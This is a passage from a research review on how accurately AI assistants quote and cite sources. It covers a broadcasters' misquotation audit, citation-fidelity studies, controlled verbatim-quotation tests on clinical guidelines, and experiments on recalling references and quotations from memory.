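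The headline figure of 12% covers only significant issues. Journalists rated another 28% of the answers as having "some issues", a rating they could choose when a quotation was reworded but kept its meaning. The 12% is therefore closer to the *Masson* test of material change. The share would be larger, perhaps as much as 40%, by the editors' stricter standard of exact words. The table does not give an exact figure for false quotations, because the same ratings also cover genuine words credited to the wrong speaker.

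The assistants ranked differently on quotations and on factual accuracy, which were assessed separately. Gemini did worst on quotations but had the fewest answers with significant factual issues, 14% of 675. Copilot did best on quotations and had significant factual issues in 18% of its answers. Copying words exactly and getting facts right seem to be partly separate abilities, so a developer who measures only factual accuracy could miss a problem with quotations.

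Gemini's result may also reflect how it cites. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and journalists often had nothing to compare its quotations with. This probably explains why they chose "don't know" more often for Gemini than for the other assistants. Some journalists may have treated a quotation without a source as a significant issue even if the words were genuine.

### Counting answers instead of quotations

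Journalists gave each answer a single rating for all its quotations, so an answer with one false quotation among five could receive the same rating as one whose only quotation was false. The 12% is therefore not the share of quotations that were wrong.

The published results do not include the number of quotations, so a reader cannot work out an error rate per quotation. Suppose that every answer had three quotations. If each of the 128 answers with significant issues had one bad quotation, about 4% of all quotations would be bad. If all three were bad, the figure would be 12%. Without the assumption of three quotations per answer, it could exceed 12%, because the faulty answers might have had more quotations than the rest.

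The rate per answer is still useful to users, because it estimates the chance that an answer with quotations contains a seriously faulty one. It is less useful for comparing assistants, because it depends on how many quotations each answer contains. If an assistant gets 4% of quotations wrong, and the errors are independent, 4% of its answers with one quotation will contain an error, as will about 18% of its answers with five. The Swedish broadcaster SVT reported that Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four assistants, so its low figure may partly reflect fewer chances to make errors. Length does not explain Gemini's high figure well, because broadcasters described many of its answers as short too.

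The share of answers with significant quotation issues ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 25% at another. But the sets of evaluations averaged only about 46 answers with quotations, and chance alone would produce most of the spread in samples of that size.

Two features of the test probably lowered the figures. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. In everyday use, an assistant that can't open an article has to rely on other sites for its quotations. The project teams also rechecked every issue that journalists had rated as significant, but the published method describes no similar check of answers with a clean rating. Any false quotation a journalist missed would have stayed in the "no issues" column.

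### What the assistants did to the words

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity attributed a sentence to Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, and linked to a BBC article that quotes her. The table shows her words in the article beside Perplexity's version.

| BBC article | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "The bottom line is that" | (left out) |
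| "our members" | "Our members" |
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Perplexity kept the number and the order of the sentence but replaced nearly everything else with synonyms. Without quotation marks, the result would be a fair paraphrase, apart from the last phrase. "Mitigation" could include phasing in the cuts or offering people other jobs, whereas "compensation" normally means money. An entailment judge might well accept the sentence, but a verbatim match would reject it at the third word.

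The same answer had two other quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. One, attributed to the union, described an "assault on wages and working conditions". The other, attributed to a council spokesperson, was "We have taken measures to support Birmingham City Council employees", which is an odd way for a council to refer to its own staff. A search can't prove that nobody ever said these words, and the EBU writes only that they appear to be made up. They are still false quotations, because the BBC did not find them in the articles the answer cited. The answer is not part of the 12% because it responded to a custom question. If it had been included, its three false quotations would have counted once.

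Gemini altered a quotation when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It quoted a satirical radio segment as saying "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" ("it's not a Nazi hello, no, no"). The broadcaster's transcript reads "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »". Gemini changed the tense, inserted the *ne* that French speakers often drop, and added "non, non". The Associated Press forbids changing quotations even to correct grammar. The link beside the quotation led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of this.

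Missing quotation marks are harder to count. The form had no separate question for NPR's complaint about Perplexity. It covered only whether direct quotations matched their sources, and copied words match even without quotation marks. Journalists also had to recognise a quotation before they could rate it. When Gemini wrote that Hungary had passed a "slave law", with quotation marks but no speaker, SVT's evaluator could not tell whether these were somebody's words or, if so, whose. The published results give no rate for unmarked quotations.

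### Conclusions credited to a broadcaster

The form had no separate question about inference. The closest item was on "editorialization", the broadcasters' term for adding a judgement that the cited source does not contain. Journalists found significant cases in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that referred to their own broadcaster's content. In one, ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had set tariffs by "simplistic, even flawed" methods and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Readers cannot tell from the citation whether ChatGPT took the judgement from another source or inferred it from facts in RTBF's reporting.

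In a case from Georgia, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on 1tv.ge, the website of the public broadcaster GPB, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". This inference is invalid because a lack of coverage doesn't show that GPB denied the event. The wording also combines "Therefore", which marks a conclusion, with "according to", which marks a restatement. A careful reader could spot the error because Perplexity stated its premise, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would think GPB had reported that Musk did not use the salute.

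Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to any of its pages, or linked to a different organisation. One answer contained the phrase "CBC News emphasizes", although none of its five sources came from the Canadian broadcaster. Journalists noted incorrect or uncheckable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request to use a broadcaster's reporting by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. If so, people who don't ask for a particular source may see fewer such attributions.

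### The BBC's first round

In the first round, the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions and published the results in February 2025. It found eight quotations attributed to its articles that an assistant had altered or that did not appear on the cited page (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). None of the eight came from ChatGPT. Sixty-two answers cited BBC quotations, so the BBC put the error rate at 13%.

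The 13% is eight quotations with errors divided by 62 answers, although the BBC's own summary, which Owen (2025) reproduces, describes it as 13% "of the quotes". If any answer had more than one quotation, the rate per quotation was below 13%. If two of the errors were in the same answer, the rate per answer was below 13% too. With so few cases, the margin of error is also wide, from about 7% to 23%.

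The 13% from the first round and the 12% from the second measure different things. The first figure includes any alteration to a quotation from the BBC, while the second includes only significant issues but covers quotations from all sources. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, whereas the broadcasters used free versions in the second. Because 22 organisations had to agree on the second-round questions well in advance, fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

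EBU compares the assistants' answers that the BBC evaluated in the two rounds, 362 in the first and 237 in the second. The share with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The choice of questions may account for some of this improvement. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations, so it can't show whether the assistants had become better at quoting.

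### A five-level scale for citations

Checking a single answer could take journalists several hours. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model as the judge to check far more material. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as programming, law and medicine. In March and April 2026 they put each question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. They used the companies' interfaces for programmers, so the consumer apps may behave somewhat differently.

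The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and paired each page with the part of the answer that cited it, usually a sentence or two. This gave them 761,495 usable pairs. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each pair on a scale of fidelity to the source. The examples in the table are invented and based on a hypothetical source that reads, "In a trial of adults, the drug may have shortened colds by a day."

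| Level | Meaning | Example of a citing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Supported | The source supports every claim | A trial in adults suggests that the drug may shorten colds by a day. |
| 4, Amplified | The sentence omits an important qualifier | The drug may shorten colds by a day. |
| 3, Contradicted | The sentence states a hedged claim as certain, or reverses the claim | In a trial, the drug shortened adults' colds by a day. |
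| 2, Misattributed | The source has only loosely related evidence | The drug is a popular treatment for colds. |
| 1, Fabricated | The source supports none of the claims | The drug went on sale in 1998. |

A yes-or-no test of support has no separate categories for the middle three levels. Level 4 helps distinguish a summary from a distortion. Both leave something out, but a summary claims less than its source, whereas the level 4 example claims more because it also covers children.

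The study's main failure rate leaves out lost qualifiers and reversed meanings. Seo and colleagues count only levels 1 and 2 as failures, which puts the rate at 30.6% of citations, with 24.5% at level 1 alone. They exclude levels 3 and 4 on the grounds that the source contains the claim in some form, so a reader can find it there. But a reader who finds the opposite of what the assistant wrote would surely call that a failure too. Counting those levels would probably change the total little, because most citations fell at one end of the scale or the other.

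"Fabricated" means only that the claim is not on the cited page. The claim may still be true, and another page may contain it. Inferences that combine sources have the same problem. The judge checks one page at a time, so it might give a low grade to both citations for the inference about Ganymede's width, even though the two pages together establish it.

The scale does not test quotation marks either, so Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's remark could score well on it.

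Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 42.3%. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers matched sentences to pages. Anthropic and Google attach each citation to a specific passage of the answer. The other three companies only place a marker in the text, so Seo and colleagues took the two sentences around it. They consider this cautious because those sentences will include the claim that the page supports. But they may also include a neighbouring claim that the model never linked to that page.

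The judge did well on a sample of 200 pairs, scoring 0.86 for agreement with the majority of three human annotators, where 1 is perfect. A bigger concern is that the researchers could retrieve the cited page for only 63% of citations. Forums and social media were the most likely to block them, so they treat their failure rates as lower bounds. That makes sense for their separate measure of whether a source suits the subject, which 27.1% of citations failed. It is less convincing for fidelity, since an answer can reproduce a forum post as accurately as any other page.

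The study's failure rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per citation or per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but its answers averaged 12.7 citations each, and 62.9% of answers had at least one failure. If failures were independent, more than 80% of answers with that many citations would have had one. The lower observed rate suggests that failures cluster within answers, as the false quotations did in the Birmingham answer, although variation in the number of citations per answer would also lower it.

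### Search, reading or writing

Both audits measure finished answers, but an assistant can go wrong at several points before it delivers one. When Perplexity misquoted Graham, its search program may have found another article that reported her remark in different words, or passed the model only a summary of the BBC page. Or the model may have had her exact words in its context and reworded them as it wrote. The answer would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better search won't help a model that rewords text it already has. That model needs different training, or software that copies the quotation for it.

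Seo and colleagues get closer to the cause by comparing models that share a search system. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, failed on 18.0% of citations, while the company's standard model failed on 34.1%. The share of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points, so the two models probably found similar kinds of pages and used them differently. But the reasoning model gave half as many citations, and it may have kept only those it could best support. The same comparison of xAI's models found almost no difference. Seo and colleagues accept that they can't isolate the cause while companies keep their search systems closed. Controlled tests avoid this problem by placing the source in the model's context, which is one reason their results look better.

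### How quickly the figures date

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the broadcasters' test. By 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published the report, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an account of an event in Geneva, still cited the 45% overall rate in July 2026. Seo and colleagues tested newer models, but they warn that their rankings could reverse within a quarter.

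More recent audits do not necessarily update the count of false quotations. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) is about chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

The EBU wants a faster method that relies less on journalists, and checking quotations is a good place to start. A program could submit the same questions every month, extract each quoted string and search for it on the linked page. It could also calculate the error rate per quotation, which neither round of the broadcasters' research provides. People would still have to check translations, recorded speech and who said the quoted words.

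## Controlled tests of exact quotation and of support

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same source text to fourteen models from six companies. Each model had to answer clinical questions and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Most copied almost perfectly, but many of their genuine quotations supported only part of the claim.

### Questions from four guidelines

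The source texts were four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. For example, one question asked how to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes whose reading was 145/90. Because GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, the guidelines probably contained the answers.

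A DeepSeek model then chose about four guideline sections per question from short summaries. In trials, its choices included the exact subsection behind the question about 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed set of choices so that every model read the same text. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and "a SHORT verbatim passage copied from the section text".

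These conditions are close to ideal, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence was usually present, the text was clean and the instruction to quote was explicit.

### Checking a claim step by step

The check begins by finding the claims in an answer. A program removes the markers, records their positions and splits the remaining text into sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model, then selects the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim and leaves out fragments, refusals and remarks about the text.

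Next, the program tests whether each claim has a citation. It counts a marker only for the nearest claim before it, and only if no other marker comes between them. If a model puts all its markers at the end of the answer, most of its claims count as uncited, even if every quotation is accurate.

The program then runs a verbatim match against the section named in the marker. A quotation can pass in three ways.

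| Match | What the program allows |
|---|---|
| Exact | No differences: every character is the same |
| Normalised | Differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and the style of quotation marks, and the loss of reference numbers, bullets and table markup |
| Elided | An ellipsis in place of omitted words, if the fragments occur in the section in the same order; at least two fragments must have ten characters or more, and the program ignores shorter ones |

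The rule for ellipses catches some misleading cuts but not others. It would reject "Ganymede is the largest ... planet", but only because "planet" has fewer than ten characters. It would accept "Ganymede is the largest ... dwarf planet", which is just as misleading. It could also accept an invented short word between two ellipses. These gaps barely affect the results, because elided matches made up 7.3% of quotations for one model and at most 2.1% for the others. Another weakness is that GPT-4o had transcribed the guidelines' tables and figures into text, so a quotation from a table can match the transcription without matching the printed guideline.

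Some tests are much looser. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) classifies a quotation as "exact" if its similarity to a passage reaches 0.8. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. Inserting "not" into a copied 100-character sentence reverses its meaning, but the altered sentence still scores about 0.98 against the original. The code compares the quotation with the whole passage, so a perfect 100-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage would score only 0.18 and count as inaccurate. An "exact" rate from a test like this isn't comparable with one from a string search.

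Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether the quotations support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it. Zhang and colleagues give the model the question, the claim and the claim's verbatim quotations, but not the rest of the guideline, and take the majority of three verdicts. Full support requires the quotation to support every point "directly and explicitly", so the model may mark down a valid inference that takes a step of reasoning. A verdict of partial support may therefore apply either to a claim that goes beyond the quotation or to one that a reader could work out from it.

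### How far to trust the judge

Two of the study's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had rated the claim fully supported in 30 pairs, partially supported in 30 and neither in 10. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 between the judge and one author, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two authors.

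The judge is a little strict, and most of the disagreements were in that direction. Both annotators confirmed all 30 verdicts of full support, but they considered four or five of the 30 claims it rated partially supported to be fully supported. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 46%. This correction is rough because it rests on 30 pairs drawn from several models.

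GPT-5.4 also had a much higher rate of full support than Opus 5 under two other judge models. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, DeepSeek rated 37.8% of Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. The figures were nearly the same with GPT-5 mini, at 38.9% and 76.3%, and lower with Grok 4.3, at 29.6% and 64.1%.

Good agreement on short clinical quotations doesn't show that judge models are reliable in other settings. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested ten models as checkers of legal citations. In the hard cases, the researchers swapped the cited page for another page of the same court case, so the topic still matched but the specific point did not. Without extra help, the models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these errors, because they treated the shared topic as support. GPT-4o caught the most but also rejected 34.9% of correct citations. Most of the hard cases contained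 a verbatim quotation, so a string search on the swapped page would probably have exposed many errors that the models missed.

### Genuine quotations, unsupported claims

Claude Opus 5's results show most clearly that accurately copied quotations can fail to fully support a claim. Its answers contained 658 claims and 1,065 quotations. Every quotation passed the verbatim match, 99.5% of them character for character, and 645 claims (98.0%) had at least one quotation. But the judge found only 244 of the 658 claims (37.1%) fully supported. The quotations supported part of the claim in 399 other cases and none of it in two.

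| Share of the model's claims | Claude Opus 5 (658 claims) | GPT-5.4 (536) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| With a verbatim quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| At least partly supported by it | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Fully supported by it | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| Fully supported after a search for more evidence | 85.1% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

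GPT-5.4 copied slightly less reliably than Opus 5 but fully supported twice the share of its claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had only 69.0% of its quotations pass the verbatim match, and about a third of those needed the allowances for formatting. It also often wrote quoted evidence into the answer instead of placing it in a marker, so its poor result is partly due to not following the format.

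Opus 5 made 401 claims that its quotations did not fully support, and 347 of these added something the quotation didn't mention. In one, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The guideline passage it quoted gave the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The 12-week start may well be correct, but a busy clinician who sees the guideline's exact words beside the sentence could easily assume that they confirm all of it.

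In the other cases, Opus 5 overstated a point in the quotation. It strengthened the recommendation or dropped a hedge in 40 claims, widened the group of patients in nine and presented an association as a cause in five. A reader can catch these overstatements by comparing the claim with the quotation, but has to go back to the guideline to check an addition.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) examined 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, and found that partial support, where the evidence supports only part of the answer, was already the most common citation fault, at 24.8%. Since then, models have improved more clearly at copying text than at choosing which text to copy.

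### Long sentences and short quotations

A long claim contains more points for its quotations to support. The judge found that quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but 28.1% of its claims of 35 words or more. Opus 5 also wrote more long claims than GPT-5.4.

Claim length explains only a small part of the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%, still well below GPT-5.4's 76.9%. Opus 5 attached about 285 characters of quotation to the average claim, compared with about 260 for GPT-5.4, so it did not quote too little overall. Its claims were longer, but it also seems to have chosen passages that matched them less well.

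The instructions contributed too. Limiting an answer to two or three sentences can lead a model to pack several points into each, and asking for a short quotation can lead it to quote too little to support them all. Zhang and colleagues changed one phrase in the prompt to ask for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one. The share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Across the fourteen models, quotations grew by about a quarter, and nearly all the models copied about as accurately as before.

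Some of that improvement may be chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%. Compared with the model's average over all three runs, the new wording added about 13 points instead of 17. That is still a large effect for one phrase, so the 37.1% partly reflects how the model responded to a request for brevity.

### Evidence left in the source

Much of the missing evidence was in the text that Opus 5 had been given. Zhang and colleagues took the 345 partly supported claims that contained an addition and had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the same guideline sections for passages that supported the whole claim. A program confirmed that the passages were verbatim. The search found full support for 316 of these claims, bringing the fully supported total to 560 of 658, or 85.1%.

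Of the 98 remaining claims, 54 overstated their quotations, 29 contained additions for which the search found nothing, 13 had no verbatim quotation, and 2 had only irrelevant quotations.

The 85.1% is less reliable than the 37.1%. A program checked the wording of the new passages, but only DeepSeek judged whether they supported the claims, and the human labels covered the earlier verdicts, not this search. Finding evidence in the guideline also doesn't prove that Opus 5 got the claim from there, since it could have known the fact from training. The result still shows that many failures came from choosing too little evidence. Opus 5 already copied perfectly, so a reward for verbatim copying alone would miss those failures.

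### Pointing to the right place on a page

A model can mark where its evidence appears in a document instead of quoting it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages. The models received the pages as images or PDF files. For each answer, they had to give the page number and the coordinates of a box around the supporting paragraph, table or figure.

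An automated process built the questions and the reference answers. AI models collected related passages, wrote questions about them and discarded any that a model could answer without the document. The researchers then masked one passage at a time and counted it as crucial evidence if a strong model could no longer answer the question. Human experts audited 200 of the results and gave the evidence an average score of 4.91 out of 5.

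The main metric is strict attributed accuracy. An answer scores 1 if it meets the following condition, and otherwise 0:

Answer ≥ 4 and (Relevance ≥ 4 or Recall ≥ 0.6)

A judge model grades the answer's correctness and the relevance of the marked evidence, each from 0 to 5. Recall is the share of crucial passages that the tested model's boxes match. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. A model that finds good evidence elsewhere in the document still gets credit through the relevance grade.

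| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Strict attributed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4 gave slightly better answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was much worse at pointing to the evidence. In one example, both models correctly listed the hourly rates for extending a contract, including $170 for a technical lead in the first year. Gemini marked the table with those rates, but GPT-5.4 marked a different table. The corresponding rate there was $145, so a reader who followed the citation would conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

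The first column averages grades and the second counts answers that pass a threshold, so the gap between them is not the share of correct answers with bad evidence. In Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the failures, 35% to 52%, depending on the model, were correct answers that pointed to the wrong page or passage or had no box at all. Another 1% to 5% were correct answers that pointed to the right passage with a badly drawn box, and the rest were wrong answers.

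Image resolution also affected the scores. Halving the number of pixels cut Qwen3-VL-235B's attributed accuracy from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Several of the leading commercial models received full-resolution pages, while most of the open models received smaller images, so the comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, suspected that the difficulty lay in producing coordinates. They gave six open models 719 of the questions and had them quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. A program matched each quotation to a region of the page. For Qwen3.5-27B, recall rose from 8.1% to 46.9%, and the share of correct answers without suitable evidence fell from 82.1% to 40.5%. All six models improved substantially,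 which shows that much of the original failure came from having to express the evidence as coordinates.

This does not show that the models quoted accurately. The matching program accepted paraphrases and returned a region even for an invented quotation. It also did about as well when it searched with the question and the model's answer instead of the quotations. The benefit probably came from letting the models describe the evidence in words, exact or not.

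### Why public assistants look worse

In the broadcasters' 2025 audit, 12% of answers with quotations had a significant fault, and another 28% had a lesser one. The audit differed in nearly every respect from the test in which models copied almost perfectly, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Zhang and colleagues' test | The broadcasters' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The same guideline sections for every model | Whatever each assistant's search returned |
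| Instruction | Quote verbatim after every claim | Answer the question, using the broadcaster's reporting where possible |
| Sources | Guidelines, which rarely quote anyone | News, which is full of quoted speech |
| Unit | The quotation | The answer |
| Error | The words do not occur in the cited section | A journalist finds fault with the wording or the speaker |

The choice of unit explains only part of the difference. Of GPT-5.4's 960 quotations, 25 (2.6%) failed the verbatim match. If each failure was in a different answer, 11% of its 222 answers contained one. Even this maximum is well below the audit's 40% for faults of any size, and Opus 5 had no failures.

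#### Age and size of the model

Zhang and colleagues' data are most useful on this point because every model had the same text and instruction. Small size alone does not prevent accurate copying. Gemini 3.8 Flash copied every quotation exactly, and 99.1% of GPT-5 mini's quotations were verbatim. Three other small models did badly, with 66.2% verbatim for GPT-4.1 mini, 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

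A model's age probably matters, but the data do not isolate its effect. GPT-4.1 mini came out in April 2025, shortly before the broadcasters' test. It was also the only one of the fourteen models that did not reason before answering, so its gap with GPT-5 mini could come from newer training, reasoning or both. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) also found that small models struggled. When told to copy evidence verbatim, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B often returned text that differed from the source by a few words.

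Newer models are also better at finding the right passage. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and a piece of literary criticism with one quotation removed, then asked them to supply the missing quotation. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT during the broadcasters' test, got 24.3% right, while the newer GPT-4.1 got 51.0%. The scoring allowed small differences in wording, so the test measures the choice of passage more than exact copying.

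Larger and newer models still make mistakes with text they are given. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a task in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's remarks. It completed the task more than 90% of the time, but some of its answers joined fragments from separate places, which in a news story would be a spliced quotation.

A model that cites well can also quote badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate of the ten models Seo and colleagues audited, but it was one of the worst at copying in the clinical test. Finding a page that supports a claim evidently doesn't take the same care as copying its words, though the two tests also attached citations in different ways.

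#### Instruction, context and search

The other explanations are plausible, but these experiments can't separate them. Zhang and colleagues varied how much evidence the prompt requested, but they told every model to quote verbatim. An assistant writing a news summary has no such instruction, and it may treat quotation marks as part of the style.

Every model in the controlled tests also had the source text, so the results can't show how often public assistants misquote a source because their search didn't retrieve it.

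Searching in several steps adds more chances for error. Ma and colleagues found that irrelevant documents can make answers worse even when the right document is present. When they removed the irrelevant ones, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer score rose from 53.3 to 66.7. They did not measure the effect on quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that 81.8% of citations in their biomedical test pointed to the first two of five documents, so the order of search results may influence what a model quotes.

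An experiment could separate these factors by putting the broadcasters' questions to the same model under four conditions. The researchers would either supply the relevant article or let the model search for it, in each case with and without an instruction to quote exactly. They would need to save everything the search returned, so that a program could compare each quotation with the text the model had. Repeating the test with an older and a newer model would show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

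## Experiments on quoting from memory and on how models copy

In the controlled tests, every model had the source in its context, and most copied it almost perfectly. Without the source, a model can draw only on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In experiments on this kind of memory, models often recalled famous material exactly but rarely did so with other material. Other researchers studied the inside of models and found that copying words and carrying over their meaning depend partly on different components. This could help explain why a model rewords text that is in its context.

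### Recalling references

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Niimi told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, then checked the 100 records by hand, mainly against Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

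For 81 of the records that matched a real paper, Niimi measured how close each came to the true record. A program converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count:

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

This line accounts for 56% of the variation (R² = 0.56). By the formula, ten times as many citations add about 0.2 to the similarity, whether the count goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Niimi attributes this to reference lists, blogs and course materials repeating the details of much-cited papers, which makes those details appear more often in the training data. The study did not measure that repetition directly and used citation counts as a stand-in.

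Niimi also identifies two thresholds. At about 90 citations, the model begins to shift from inventing details to recalling them, and near-verbatim recall begins at 1,248 citations. The second figure is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, so it shows only where such recall became possible. Errors continued above it, including in Niimi's own examples of papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

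In the most-cited of these, GPT-4.1 named the right authors for a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Several survey papers on the subject have similar titles. Niimi calls this mixing of several sources memory interference, and the result resembles a spliced quotation.

Among the 68 partly correct records, titles and first authors were correct steadily more often as citations increased, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for well-known papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular. GPT-4.1 may also have copied the year from its prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All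 four of the faulty records above give that year.

### From references to sentences

Niimi's study measures bibliographic details, so it gives no error rate for quotations. Its similarity score would also be too lenient for quotations, because one record with invented co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers still scored 0.798.

People who cite a paper repeat its title exactly, but most describe its contents in their own words. A sentence from the middle of a paper with 1,000 citations may therefore appear only a few times in the training data, and a sentence from an obscure report may appear once or never. Given the link between repetition and recall, a model asked to quote such a text could well get the title and general argument right but alter the wording.

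*FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn the facts and style of documents without memorising any of the text verbatim. The usual test for verbatim memory is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 6.9 billion parameters could sometimes produce the memorised continuation even after researchers replaced words in the opening with synonyms. A user who half remembers a famous passage may therefore still get the rest word for word. Developers can also suppress recitation, as the makers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) did.

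### Invented quotations and missing speakers

*QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of invented quotations, asked models to fill gaps in 600 Chinese and English passages with famous quotations from memory. The quotations were real 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 48% of the time for Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family.

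Models could give a real quotation that was still the wrong one. Some passages named the author or work the quotation should come from, and GPT-4o scored only 0.23 out of 1 for matching it. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.39. These models are old now, and the scores do not separate altered quotations from fabricated ones.

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models quotations of 5 to 30 words and asked for the author of each. The models could not search, and the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. The main set had 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, and at least six models got less than 10% right. On a second set of 7,656 quotations, the best models got 21% to 23% right.

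Accuracy rose with the author's fame, which Berman and colleagues estimated from the number of Google results for the name. The main set contains equal numbers of Black and white women and men, matched for fame. This probably lowered the scores, because the researchers had to leave out many well-known white men to match the groups. Even with fame matched, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. Berman and colleagues also counted how often a quotation appears online beside its author's name. The counts were similar across the groups, so they do not explain the gap.

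The researchers then asked GPT-5.1 to summarize in one sentence the context in which each quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. The model now named the right author in only 13.0% of cases, and it named nobody for 47% to 64% of the quotations, depending on the group. When the prompt also supplied five quotations with their authors, including the right one, GPT-5.1 named that author more than 95% of the time. It readily repeated a name from its context but often left out one that it could have recalled. Berman and colleagues do not treat every omission as an error, since the prompt did not request a name, but a quotation is hard to check without one.

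### Two routes for copying

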